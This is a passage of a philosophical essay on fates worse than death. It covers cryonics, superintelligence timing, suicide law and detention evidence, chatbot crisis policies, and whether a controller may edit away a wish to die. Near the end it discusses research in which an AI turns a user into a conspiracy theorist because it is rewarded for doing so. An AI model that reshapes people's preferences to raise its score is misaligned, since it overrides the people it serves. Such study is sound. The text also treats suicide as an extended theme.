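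He prefers that early AIs have no complete description of human values, and especially no description of what people dislike more than death. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators had not approved. If people trained it on examples, they could label both deaths and fates worse than death as "bad", without distinguishing between them. Then, if its goals were reversed, they would not direct it towards anything worse than turning the world into paperclips.

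He does not ask designers to keep the same distance from extinction, because he thinks they can't. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, and most simple goals would lead a very powerful AI to kill everyone. A future worse than death is a much smaller target, since the AI would have to pick out particular terrible outcomes, so designers can stay well away from it. He thinks even tiny probabilities of something so bad are worth reducing.

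This reasoning works best against a reversed sign or a near miss, in which an AI has almost the right values. It works less well against the company and the cruel researchers that Story describes, who trap people for money or knowledge, not to make them suffer. An AI with no description of human values could do the same.

The principle is also hard to reconcile with a right to exit. If an AI's trainers gave death and endless agony the same label, the AI would have no reason to let someone escape the agony by dying. A guardian AI needs to know what is worse than death, and Yudkowsky would leave that knowledge out of early systems. Until someone could safely build a guardian AI, people would have to decide about exit themselves. For example, they could order an AI to stop an upload whenever a court had confirmed the upload's request. The AI could obey without knowing what is worse than death.

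### Story's objection to the free bet

Story uses trap situations to attack a popular argument for cryonics. Advocates reason that a person who isn't preserved will certainly stay dead, while a person who is preserved will either stay dead, which is no worse, or come back to a life that is much better than nothing. In game theory, this would make preservation *weakly dominant*, meaning it never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better. Ettinger made the argument in 1964, and the bioethicist David Shaw has since compared it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have little to lose and eternal happiness to gain. Preservation costs $80,000 or more, usually paid through life insurance. Many advocates think this is trivial compared with the possible gain, and Story sets the cost aside.

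Story objects that a person might be revived into suffering they cannot escape. That would be worse than staying dead, so preservation is a gamble. His objection does not require an estimate of how likely this outcome is, only that it is a real possibility.

He does not count every imaginable trap. He thinks people can ignore the possibility that everyone lives in a computer simulation whose owners plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. A botched revival might cause a few minutes of pain before permanent death, but that is hardly worse than no revival. He takes the scenarios with the researchers and the company more seriously because people sometimes harm others when it is useful to them, and because technology companies already run virtual worlds that some people find unbearably tedious.

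A trap can also arise without anyone being cruel or greedy. In a 2022 article, Story imagined a woman whose brain the preservation process damages beyond repair. Her revivers keep her alive for centuries with severe dementia, unable to enjoy her life or to end it. The article also described an earlier version of the virtual world, which ran at 1,000 times normal speed and gave its residents 50,000 years. Both that figure and the later one of 500,000 are illustrations rather than forecasts.

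Story argues that nobody can be sure a society advanced enough to revive people would be too decent to trap them, though he accepts that it may be. In 2022 he thought refusing preservation was arguably the safer and better option. By 2024 he was more cautious, and allowed that cryonics might be a good gamble, though perhaps nobody can yet show that it is.

### Putting numbers on the gamble

Suppose, for illustration, that a person who signs up has a 5% chance of a good revival and a 0.5% chance of a trap, and otherwise stays dead, which counts as zero. If G is how good the revival would be and B is how bad the trap would be, the expected value of signing up is 0.05G − 0.005B. Signing up is therefore worthwhile only if the trap would be less than ten times as bad as the revival would be good.

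A long or painful trap could easily be worse than that. Suppose the good revival still has a 5% chance and would bring 1,000 good years. The table shows how small the chance of a trap must be for signing up to be worthwhile.

| Length of the trap | Good years needed to outweigh one year in it | Chance of the trap must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 50 | 0.1% |
| 500,000 years | 1 | 0.01% |
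| 500,000 years | 50 | 0.0002% |

The last two rows make cryonics look slightly worse than it should, because a computer that could give someone 500,000 bad years could also give someone 500,000 good ones. If the good and bad outcomes were equally long and intense, signing up would be an excellent bet at the original odds. The case against it is stronger if the worst pain is more intense than any pleasure, or if people get less and less out of extra good years while pain never becomes easier to bear.

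A reliable way to die would improve the bet far more. Someone who could always choose death would risk only a limited period of misery, so Ettinger's argument would be nearly right. The exception, as Story points out, is that a person could be deeply miserable and free to die but still unwilling to do it.

G is also hard to estimate. Story draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, such as having a first child, which teaches people what something is like and changes what they want. Someone in 400 BCE could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, and a person deciding about revival now is in a similar position. Story thinks they could still rationally choose it out of curiosity, but they cannot assume that it would benefit them.

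### Tiny chances of enormous harm

However unlikely a trap is, someone can imagine one that lasts long enough to outweigh its low probability. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens to use magic powers to torture an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can keep naming larger numbers until even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying him.

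A person who reasoned like this about traps would have to avoid anything that might make a trap even slightly more likely, not only cryonics, and they could never be sure what that was. The same problem arises when the possible outcome is very good instead of very bad, as with the guardian AI that kept people in misery for a small chance of 10,000 good years, and Shaw's claim that the benefits of cryonics are "virtually infinite".

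One answer is that longer traps may be less likely, since somebody has to keep supplying the power and keep wanting the person there. Suppose a 1,000-year trap has a 0.5% chance, and each tenfold increase in length makes a trap a hundred times less likely. The 1,000-year trap then adds 5 expected years of suffering, the 10,000-year trap adds 0.5, and all the possible traps together add less than 6. But if each tenfold increase makes a trap only ten times less likely, each longer trap adds another 5 years, and the total keeps growing up to the longest trap the available energy could sustain. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

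Whether a precaution is reasonable also depends on how much people give up by taking it. A small risk can justify wearing a seat belt but not never leaving the house. Yudkowsky's principle seems reasonable because he thinks AI designers can stay far from the worst outcomes and still build something useful. People who refuse preservation give up more, because they lose nearly all of whatever chance there is of a good revival.

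### Whether refusing preservation would help

Refusing preservation might not keep a person out of a trap, because a hostile AI could try to reconstruct them from records. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance of this whether or not they sign up, and that the reconstruction would be the same person. The total chance of a trap is then 0.55% if they sign up and 0.05% if they refuse. Reconstruction adds the same risk to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. It would matter only if refusing did little to reduce the total risk.

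With these numbers, a person who refuses is eleven times less likely to end up in a trap than someone who signs up, because they are very unlikely to come back at all. Refusing can look worse if we compare only the people who do come back. Those who had refused would always be in a trap, compared with about 10% of those who had signed up, because anyone who ignores a clear refusal probably does not care about the person who made it.

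People who are alive when these technologies arrive could be trapped without signing up for anything, so it is odd to treat the danger as specific to cryonics. This possibility does not give anyone a reason to end their life now. The percentages above are made up, and nobody has reliable ones. Someone who ended their life would give up a real life, and the people in it, because of something that may never be possible. They would also lose any say in the laws and machines that could prevent it. A doctor or a crisis line can help anyone who is badly frightened by these ideas, whatever the future holds.

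### How soon to build superintelligence

Governments and AI companies face a similar gamble on everyone's behalf. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths if all went well. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

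His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400 years left. If x is the chance that the superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds when x is below about 97%.

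Bostrom's later models also include safety research, people's preference for benefits that come sooner, and their reluctance to gamble with their lives. In many of these models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He does not think the models justify any particular policy by themselves.

All these models leave out lives that are worse than death. Bostrom gives life a positive value both before and after superintelligence, and the worst outcome in his model is that everyone dies. He also notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which on his assumptions makes building one more attractive. He says the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. Someone worried about being trapped in a life worse than death could consider survival under a misaligned AI the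 worst outcome.

Readers made a similar objection in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One thought Bostrom had overlooked the possibility of large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Another suggested that he had deliberately excluded such outcomes, along with simulations, aliens and other subjects he calls "arcane". Someone else replied that "Fates worse than death are hardly arcane", arguing that they happen every day and that the medicine Bostrom imagines would make far worse ones possible. Bostrom told other critics in the discussion that he was working out what his narrow standpoint implied, as one part of a more complex view, and was not defending that standpoint as the correct one.

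Bostrom's simplest model gives a very different result if it includes a trap, meaning a future of inescapable suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trap lasts 500,000 years and each year in it cancels out one good year. Even with no risk of extinction, building superintelligence would be worthwhile only if the chance of the trap was below about 0.27%, or one in 370. The model assumes good lives of 1,400 years, and the limit would be much higher if they could last as long as the trap. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, partly because it leaves out uploads with backups.

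Some of his models also discount the future, typically by 3% a year. At that rate, if someone lived through a trap at normal speed, their suffering a century from now would count for only about 5% as much as their suffering today. A trap of any length, even a million years, would count as no more than about 33 years, which hides the duration that makes a trap so bad.

If safety research made traps less likely, there would be more reason to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching at once is best if there is no risk of extinction. But suppose there is a 0.1% chance of the 500,000-year trap, and research reduces that chance by a tenth each year. Launching now would then be worth about 899 good years per person, and waiting a year would be worth about 926, even counting the people who would die during the delay. However, Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a powerful system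 of control and push the world towards totalitarianism, and a totalitarian state might not let people leave.

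## Does suicide prevention today justify a permanent ban on dying?

Democracies stop people from killing themselves every day, when police take a suicidal person to hospital or a doctor keeps a patient on a locked ward, and most people approve. The law and evidence behind this practice mostly cover people in crisis. Someone who wanted a guardian AI to forbid every chosen death could argue that it would only be doing the same thing more reliably and for longer, but that argument works only if the law and evidence also cover healthy people who have wanted to die for decades.

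### From crime to care

English law treated suicide as a grave crime for well over a thousand years, according to *The Decriminalisation of Suicide*, a thesis from the London School of Economics. People who survived an attempt could go to prison. Parliament abolished the crime with the *Suicide Act 1961*, but encouraging or assisting someone else's suicide is still an offence under section 2 of the Act.

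The Act removed a punishment without giving anyone a right to die. People in England and Wales are at liberty to end their lives only in Feinberg's barest sense, which is that they have no legal duty to stay alive. Doctors may still detain them to prevent a suicide. Removing the punishment would not help an upload that could not die because its operator had never provided a way to stop.

### What courts have decided

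Supporters of a permanent ban would find their strongest legal arguments in American law. In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold Washington State's law against helping someone to die, as Oregon State University's *The Right to Die* records. The law only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, which is an easy test to pass. The Court accepted several such interests, including preserving human life and preventing suicide among the young, the elderly and people with depression or untreated pain.

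None of those interests expires after a set number of years. But the case was about whether a state may punish people who assist a suicide, and the Court has treated refusing medical care differently. In *Cruzan* (1990), it assumed that a competent adult may refuse even treatment that keeps them alive. Under that assumption, someone could refuse the next course of rejuvenation and grow old. An upload would have no comparable treatment to refuse, unless a court decided that running the software counted as treatment.

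The state sometimes has a duty to protect people from suicide. Melanie Rabone entered an English hospital in April 2005 after a suicide attempt. Staff judged her at high risk, but she was a voluntary patient, according to *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation*, a case note from the law reform charity JUSTICE. Her doctor thought staff should assess her for detention if she tried to leave. The hospital then gave her home leave, and she died by suicide the next day. WLR Daily's *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012) reports the Supreme Court's decision that the hospital had to take steps to protect her life because it knew of a "real and immediate risk", even though she was not detained. The judges also upheld an award of £5,000 to each of her parents, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012).

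The operator of a virtual world would know far more about its residents than the hospital knew about Rabone and control far more of their lives, so a court might well give it the same duty. That would make sense for a resident in a sudden crisis. The duty is harder to apply to a resident who has calmly asked to leave for twenty years. The risk that she would end her life if she could is permanent, so a duty based on risk alone would never end.

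The European Court of Human Rights partly answered this in *Haas v. Switzerland* (2011), in which a man who had had bipolar disorder for about twenty years sought help to die without the medical approval that Swiss law required. The judges held that the right to private life includes deciding how and when one's life ends, so long as the person can decide freely and act on the decision (Buyse, 2011, *States Not Obliged to Assist Persons Wishing to Commit Suicide*). The state's duty to protect people from themselves applies to decisions they did not reach freely and consciously. On this reasoning, the operator's duty to stop the resident would end once it was clear that her decision was free.

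Haas still lost, because European countries disagree so widely about assisted dying that the European court gives each of them a lot of discretion. The Swiss Federal Court had already distinguished a right to choose death from a right to help with it (judgment text on lagen.nu). In *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024), the European court also found that Hungary had not violated the rights of a man with motor neurone disease by denying him an assisted death. A person in compulsory existence would have a stronger claim than either man, because the controller would have taken away an ability that people have always had.

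Germany recognises the broadest right to choose death. Its parliament had made it a crime to offer help with suicide as a regular service, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck that law down (*Criminalisation of assisted suicide services unconstitutional*, 2020). The court held that everyone has a right to a self-determined death, at every stage of life and whether or not they are ill, and that nobody has to justify the decision to the state. The right includes accepting help from someone willing to give it, but nobody has to help.

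The German judges accepted that a legislature may try to prevent suicide by protecting free decision-making, improving palliative care and acting against social pressure to die. They took that pressure seriously, partly because many people who seek help to die say they do not want to burden their relatives. But they held that the state may not leave people with "only a theoretical but no actual prospect" of deciding for themselves. It cannot make the right unusable in order to prevent copycat suicides, or expect people to go abroad to exercise it.

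A guardian AI that heard every request and refused every one would fail this test. Refusing because everyone else would grieve would probably fail too. The ruling binds the German state, but a company running a virtual world from another country might ignore it. In 2023 the German parliament voted down two bills that would have set detailed rules for assisted suicide.

### What happens after a crisis

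Much of the case for stopping a suicidal person rests on what happens to people who survive an attempt. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. In the typical study, about 2% had died by suicide a year later, and around 7% after more than nine years.

Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, updated this with 177 papers. By their estimates, 1.6% of patients die by suicide within one year, 3.9% within five and 4.2% within ten. Their long-term figure is lower than that of Owens and colleagues, perhaps because they included many more studies and pooled them statistically instead of reporting medians. On either estimate, more than nine in ten people had not died by suicide about a decade later. Non-fatal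 repetition is more common, at about 16% within a year and 22% within five. *Psychotherapy after a suicide attempt*, a German review, reports that the great majority of people who attempt suicide do so only once.

The danger is also greatest early on. In Carroll and colleagues' estimates, the first year accounts for more than a third of the deaths in the first ten years, though this is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* followed young people after their first hospital treatment for self-harm. About 17% harmed themselves again within a year, nearly half of them in the first month. This is a good reason to act fast and stay in close touch for some weeks. *Risk factors for mortality after hospitalization for suicide attempt*, an Italian study, notes that the risk of death remains raised for many years.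 That is a reason for long-term care, but it does not show that anyone needs long-term detention.

These figures are limited even as evidence about crises. Both reviews included self-harm by people who had no intention of dying, so they may make recovery from a real wish to die look more common than it is. Nearly 80% of the papers Carroll and colleagues reviewed came from Europe. The studies counted deaths, so they don't show how many survivors were glad to be alive. Some may have gone on wanting to die for years without acting on it.

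The figures also do not show that care is why so many people survived. Carroll and colleagues found no evidence that repeat self-harm was less common in studies published since 2000 than in earlier ones. Most of these people might have survived with less help than they got, or more of them might have done well with better help.

### When doctors disagree

American hospitals hold people against their will about 1.2 million times a year. Comparing the patients whom doctors hold with those they release does not show whether holding people helps, because doctors try to hold the people in most danger. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by studying emergency doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When these doctors finish with a patient, they take the most urgent case on the list, so it is largely chance which doctor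 a patient sees. The share of assessed patients whom each doctor holds also varies widely, from 64% near one end of the range to 93% near the other.

Suppose two similar patients arrive during the same shift, and one sees a doctor who holds nearly everyone while the other sees a doctor who holds fewer people. If patients like the first do worse on average, the most likely explanation is that holding them did harm. Emanuel and colleagues applied this idea to 16,630 first assessments of adults under 65, made between 2014 and 2023. They estimated that 43% were judgement calls, in which some doctors would have held the person and others would not. The results for this group over the next three months were as follows.

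| Outcome within three months | If the doctor released them | If the doctor held them |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Faced a charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

So for every hundred borderline patients whom doctors held, about one more died than if they had not been held. This may be partly because being held disrupted people's lives. More than half of those in the study had worked in the previous year, and patients can rarely ring their employer before going into hospital. Earnings fell by about 19% in the following quarter. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, the share who used one in the following month rose by 1.5 percentage points.

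The findings are preliminary and do not cover patients whom every doctor would hold. Those patients may be in the most danger, and a hold may well save some of their lives. Allegheny County also holds a high share of the people its doctors assess, 78%. In a place that held fewer, the borderline patients might be more seriously ill and might benefit from being held. The deaths include overdoses, not all of which were suicides. The method also assumes that the emergency doctor affects patients only through the decision to hold them, which nobody can test directly.

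Someone who supports emergency care can accept all this and ask doctors to choose more carefully whom they hold. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to forbid every chosen death as a precaution, because holding people as a precaution seems to have harmed those who may not have needed it.

A world in which nobody could die would also hide this kind of mistake. Emanuel and colleagues could tell something was wrong partly because more people died. Under a ban that worked perfectly, no one would die by suicide, however miserable the ban made them, so a controller that judged its success by counting deaths would think it was doing extremely well.

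### What a permanent ban would leave out

The evidence gives strong grounds for stopping someone in a crisis. The danger is highest soon afterwards, most survivors do not go on to die by suicide, and a short delay is a small burden compared with what the person could lose. But none of these studies followed healthy people whose wish to die had stayed the same for decades, and hospital records are a poor place to look for them. Carroll and colleagues note that only about half of the people who die by suicide have previously harmed themselves, so many never appear in this kind of research. Nobody has lived long enough for researchers to study a wish to die that lasts three hundred years.

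At 150, Helen had been free of depression for sixty years and had wanted to stop living for twenty. She has little in common with these patients except the wish to die. She might change her mind, but we can infer very little about whether she will from the fact that a 34-year-old who came to hospital last night will probably not die by suicide.

Today's powers also have limits that a permanent ban would not have. In Pennsylvania, an emergency doctor can hold someone for up to five days. To hold the person longer, ward staff must ask a court, which usually hears the case about three days after the assessment and can add 20 days. Further extensions last 90 or 180 days. In the Allegheny County data, 63% of holds ended within five days, and staff asked for 180 days in fewer than 1% of all the cases doctors assessed.

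A court can renew the longest extensions, so a hold could in principle last for years, but each renewal requires someone to show that the patient still meets the legal test. A guardian AI could also hold hearings, but they would be a formality unless some people won.

Hospitals hold people to treat them, so once Helen has recovered from a depression, the hospital has no more reason to hold her. Under a ban, she would have to stay alive even if she had nothing to recover from.

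Doctors today also know that their patients will die eventually. If they wrongly prevent the death of a man of seventy, the mistake can last a few decades at most, and if he comes to depend on a treatment, he can usually refuse it. Under a permanent ban, the same mistake could last as long as the power supply. People who approve of emergency detention have never had to decide whether they would accept that, because it has never been possible. Defenders of a guardian AI can still argue that wrongly allowing a death is also worse when lives are longer, but no study of hospital patients provides evidence about that.

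### Chatbots and people at risk

AI systems have begun to do some of the work of noticing that a person is suicidal. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed some 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year. A New York law in force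 since November 2025 requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

AI developers have their own rules. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, they must not encourage or enable self-harm. They should let the person feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis contacts where appropriate. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models requires them to point people to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that deployed the model has restricted it to another subject. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would also try to contact the parents of users under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach a parent and harm was imminent.

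These rules do not distinguish a crisis from a settled wish to die. This is reasonable for a chatbot, since it usually cannot examine the person or check what they say, and a crisis number does no harm to someone who does not need it.

Much less information is available about results. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company set this test itself, and the test measured the model's replies, not whether anyone was safer afterwards. The referral counts that California has asked for won't show that either, because a company could make more referrals without more people calling the crisis line.

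A company that wanted to do more than refer people would soon face many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a system correctly flags 90% of those 1.2 million people and wrongly flags only 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 1.1 million people who were at risk and 8 million who were not, so almost nine in ten alarms would be false. That hardly matters if each alarm only brings up a phone number. But if each one sent the police to someone's door, millions of people a week would face an assessment they did not need, and some of them would be borderline patients like those the Allegheny County doctors seem to have harmed by holding them.

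All of this falls far short of control over life and death. An adult can ignore a chatbot's advice or end the conversation. If a company alerts the authorities, people decide whether to detain the user, subject to existing time limits and court review. At most, the chatbots do some of the monitoring that a controller would need.

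## May a person's wish to die be edited away?

A controller that never let anyone die would have to keep refusing people who asked to die. It could avoid this by changing them until they stopped asking, as the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* do when they operate on the unhappy. These people's existence would still be compulsory, however content they seemed.

Doctors also try to end people's wishes to die, and most people are glad they do. Anyone who objects to editing such a wish away has to explain how that differs from treatment.

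### Three ways to end a wish

Suppose a man wants to die because he is in constant pain, and his doctors cure the pain. His wish to die will probably go away too, because the doctors have removed its cause.

Suppose Helen's contract binds an operator to keep her alive for 200 years. During a depression, she believes that nobody would miss her and that she will never feel better. Her doctors treat the illness, which has distorted her judgement, and the treatment helps her see that both beliefs are false.

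Helen is 150 and healthy, and she has wanted to die for twenty years. Suppose the operator alters her brain so that she wants to go on living. Everything she used to say about her life is as true as before, and her judgement was sound. "Editing" here means only this kind of change, in which the operator changes the desire directly and leaves the person's reasons for it in place.

If a woman wants to die because she is bored, and the operator makes her incapable of boredom, it is unclear whether the operator has removed the cause of her wish or edited the wish itself. If she objected to the feeling of boredom, ending it is much like curing pain. But she might have meant that she had done everything she thought worth doing, which is a judgement about her life. Making repetition pleasant would not address that judgement. The operator would have to ask her which she meant.

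### What medicine can do now

Ketamine, an anaesthetic that can reduce suicidal thoughts within hours, is the nearest thing doctors have to a way of removing a wish to die. *Ketamine for the acute treatment of severe suicidal ideation* (Abbar, Demattei and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 156 people who had entered French psychiatric hospitals voluntarily because of suicidal thoughts. Each received two infusions of either ketamine or salt water, one day apart, on top of ordinary care. Full remission meant scoring no more than 3 out of 38 on a scale of suicidal thinking.

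| Time | In full remission on ketamine | In full remission on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours after the first infusion | 43.8% | 7.3% |
| Day 3 | 63.0% (46 of 73) | 31.6% (25 of 79) |
| Week 6 | 69.5% | 56.3% |

The benefit was clear at day 3. By week 6 most of the people on ketamine were still in remission, but so many people on placebo had recovered that the difference could have been chance. The drug worked best in people with bipolar disorder, of whom 85% were in remission at day 3, compared with 28% on placebo. Among people with depression the figures were 42% and 36%, too close to show an effect. During the six weeks, 8.2% of one group and 9.8% of the other attempted suicide, so the trial does not show that ketamine prevents attempts. Some patients may also have guessed which infusion they were getting, because ketamine can make people feel dizzy or detached from themselves.

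Later research broadly supports a fast effect but leaves its duration uncertain. *A meta-analysis of the effects of ketamine on suicidal ideation* combined 14 studies with 1,380 participants and found a significant reduction within the first day. *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Midazolam-Controlled Trial of Low-Dose Ketamine Infusion* tested ketamine in people with treatment-resistant depression, comparing it with a sedative to make it harder for participants to guess which drug they had received. One measure of suicidal thinking favoured ketamine for up to a week, while another showed no difference. *Effects of ketamine on individual symptoms and symptom networks of depression* examined participants in another trial who had no active suicidal thoughts the day after an infusion of ketamine or salt water. Over 30 days, the thoughts returned later on average in the ketamine group, but the groups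 did not differ significantly on day 30. *Recent Interventions for Acute Suicidality Delivered in the Emergency Department* describes a trial of a nasal form of the drug that had only 30 participants and whose main comparison over time was not significant.

Doctors can also prescribe esketamine, a related drug given as a nasal spray, for depression with acute suicidal thoughts. In *Esketamine versus placebo on time to remission in major depressive disorder*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report more remissions with the spray than with a placebo when patients also received standard care. They measured recovery from depression, and many of them worked for Janssen, which makes the spray.

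These treatments seem to remove a cause or treat an illness. Abbar and colleagues suggest that ketamine works by relieving mental pain, but their evidence is slight, because accounting for mental pain weakened the link between the drug and suicidal thinking only a little. The closest case to editing may be a study, summarised in *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine*, of people who had just learned that they had cancer. Their suicidal thoughts had decreased one and three days after ketamine, although they still had cancer. But a new diagnosis is a shock, and if fear or despair made them want to die, relieving those feelings removed the cause.

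All these trials treated people who were ill or in crisis, so none shows that a drug could change a settled wish like Helen's.

### Which state should decide

Deep brain stimulation raises a problem that would also face anyone who tried to edit away a wish to die in the future. A device in the chest sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The stimulation can also change a person's mood and judgement, and doctors can switch it off.

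*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a man of 62 whose brain stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions. Turning the stimulation down restored his judgement but left him bedridden, and the doctors could find no setting that avoided both problems. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move.

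The doctors asked him with the device off, because they considered him competent only then. He chose the stimulation, accepting that he would lose his sound judgement, and entered the psychiatric hospital under a legal order, as he wished.

The choice of state was fairly easy here because he was competent in only one. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, describe a harder case, in which the device changes what someone chooses without making her incompetent. They imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer who understands her options equally well with her stimulator on or off. With it on, she feels low and turns down a difficult operation that might prolong her life, but with it off, she feels more confident and is willing to have the operation.

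Meier and D'Sa would have doctors ask such patients twice, once with the stimulation on and once with it off. If the answers agree, the doctors can assume that the stimulation has not influenced the choice. If they differ, assessing competence cannot settle which answer to follow. Nor can doctors always follow the answer given without stimulation, because a person with severe epilepsy may be able to think clearly only while her stimulator is running.

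Helen would be competent both before and after an edit and would give opposite answers, so the operator cannot use her health to decide between them. But it must get permission before it edits her, and at that point it can only ask the Helen who wants to die.

### Why later approval proves little

An operator might answer that Helen will thank it afterwards. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, give some support to judging a change by how the patient later sees it. They point out that divorce or the death of a partner makes almost everyone revise their sense of who they are, so a treatment that does the same is not wrong for that reason alone. They think it matters more whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating.

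Asking patients afterward whether they approve of a treatment is sensible when it could turn out either way, but even then they can be poor judges. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people who became hypomanic (mildly manic) after starting stimulation. Neither complained of side effects, and their families reported the change. If an edit is designed to produce approval, we learn nothing from the person's answer.

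In probability theory, how much evidence should change our minds depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that Helen approves if the edit was right, divided by the chance that she approves if it was wrong. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that changing her was right. With an ordinary treatment, perhaps 90% of people are glad when it was right for them and 30% when it was wrong. The ratio is then 3, and her gladness raises our estimate from 30% to about 56%. If the edit guarantees approval, both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and our estimate stays at 30%.

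An edit that nearly guaranteed approval would be almost as uninformative. If 99% of people approved when the edit was right and 98% when it was wrong, Helen's approval would raise our estimate only from 30% to 30.2%. An objection would be more informative, lowering the estimate to about 18%, but hardly anyone would object.

This problem is far less serious with ketamine. More than a third of the people who received it in the French trial still had suicidal thoughts on day 3, so the drug does not determine what patients think. The gratitude of those who recover is also a reason in its favor.

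The argument would not work against a guardian AI that cared only about happiness, because such an AI would not need Helen's approval as evidence. It could say that the edit is right because she is happy. The likelihood ratio cannot refute that, because the disagreement is about what is good for people. But the ratio does show that Helen's agreement with the AI should not reassure someone who thinks her own judgement matters.

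### Wanting only what is available

A controller can also change desires without touching anyone's brain. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that the fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, without choosing or noticing the change. Elster concludes that people's satisfaction does not prove their society is just if they are satisfied only because they have stopped wanting what it denies them.

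Residents of a virtual world with no exit might likewise stop wanting to leave. Many would sincerely say that the question no longer interested them. Some might have deliberately made peace with what they could not change, which can be wise. Elster distinguished this from the fox's reaction. An observer could learn more by providing an exit and seeing whether the old wish returned. This test would not work on residents whose desires the operator had edited, since they would still want to stay.

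### AI that can change the preferences it serves

An AI might edit people's wishes even if nobody told it to. Engineers often describe an AI's task as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, the AI acts, the state changes, and a reward function scores the result. The AI looks for a way of acting, called a policy, with the highest expected total score. This method assumes that the person the AI serves would always score the same result the same way.

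The computer scientists Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that a person's preferences are fixed. In their model, each action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state (θ), which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, has its own reward function, so the same event can score well with one version of a person and badly with another. If no policy is best according to every version the person could become, the model does not determine which policy is right, and someone has to choose which versions' scores count.

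Their example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores that exposure −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Suppose the AI tries to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Influencing him totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into someone he does not now want to be.

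Put Helen in Bob's place, with the edit as the influence and one step per year. What the AI does depends on whose scores it uses:

| Whose scores count | What happens to Helen's wish to leave |
|---|---|
| Helen at the end | The AI edits it away at once |
| Helen at each moment | The AI edits it away if it is planning for three years or more |
| Helen at 40 | The AI edits it away if she would have wanted that at 40 |
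| One version of Helen that somebody has picked as correct | It depends on which version they picked |
| Every version of Helen | The AI leaves it alone unless she agrees |

Carroll and colleagues call the first rule "carte blanche" for influence, since the AI can ignore everything the person thought beforehand. The second rule looks fairer but becomes more dangerous as the AI plans further ahead, and a guardian AI might plan for thousands of years. The third removes the AI's reward for changing Helen's mind, but it could hold her to views she has outgrown forever. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an example of the fourth.

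The last rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the AI had done nothing. This protects Helen from editing, but often leaves the AI unable to do anything, as in Bob's case. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is neutral, which would be false if Helen were an upload with no way to die. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

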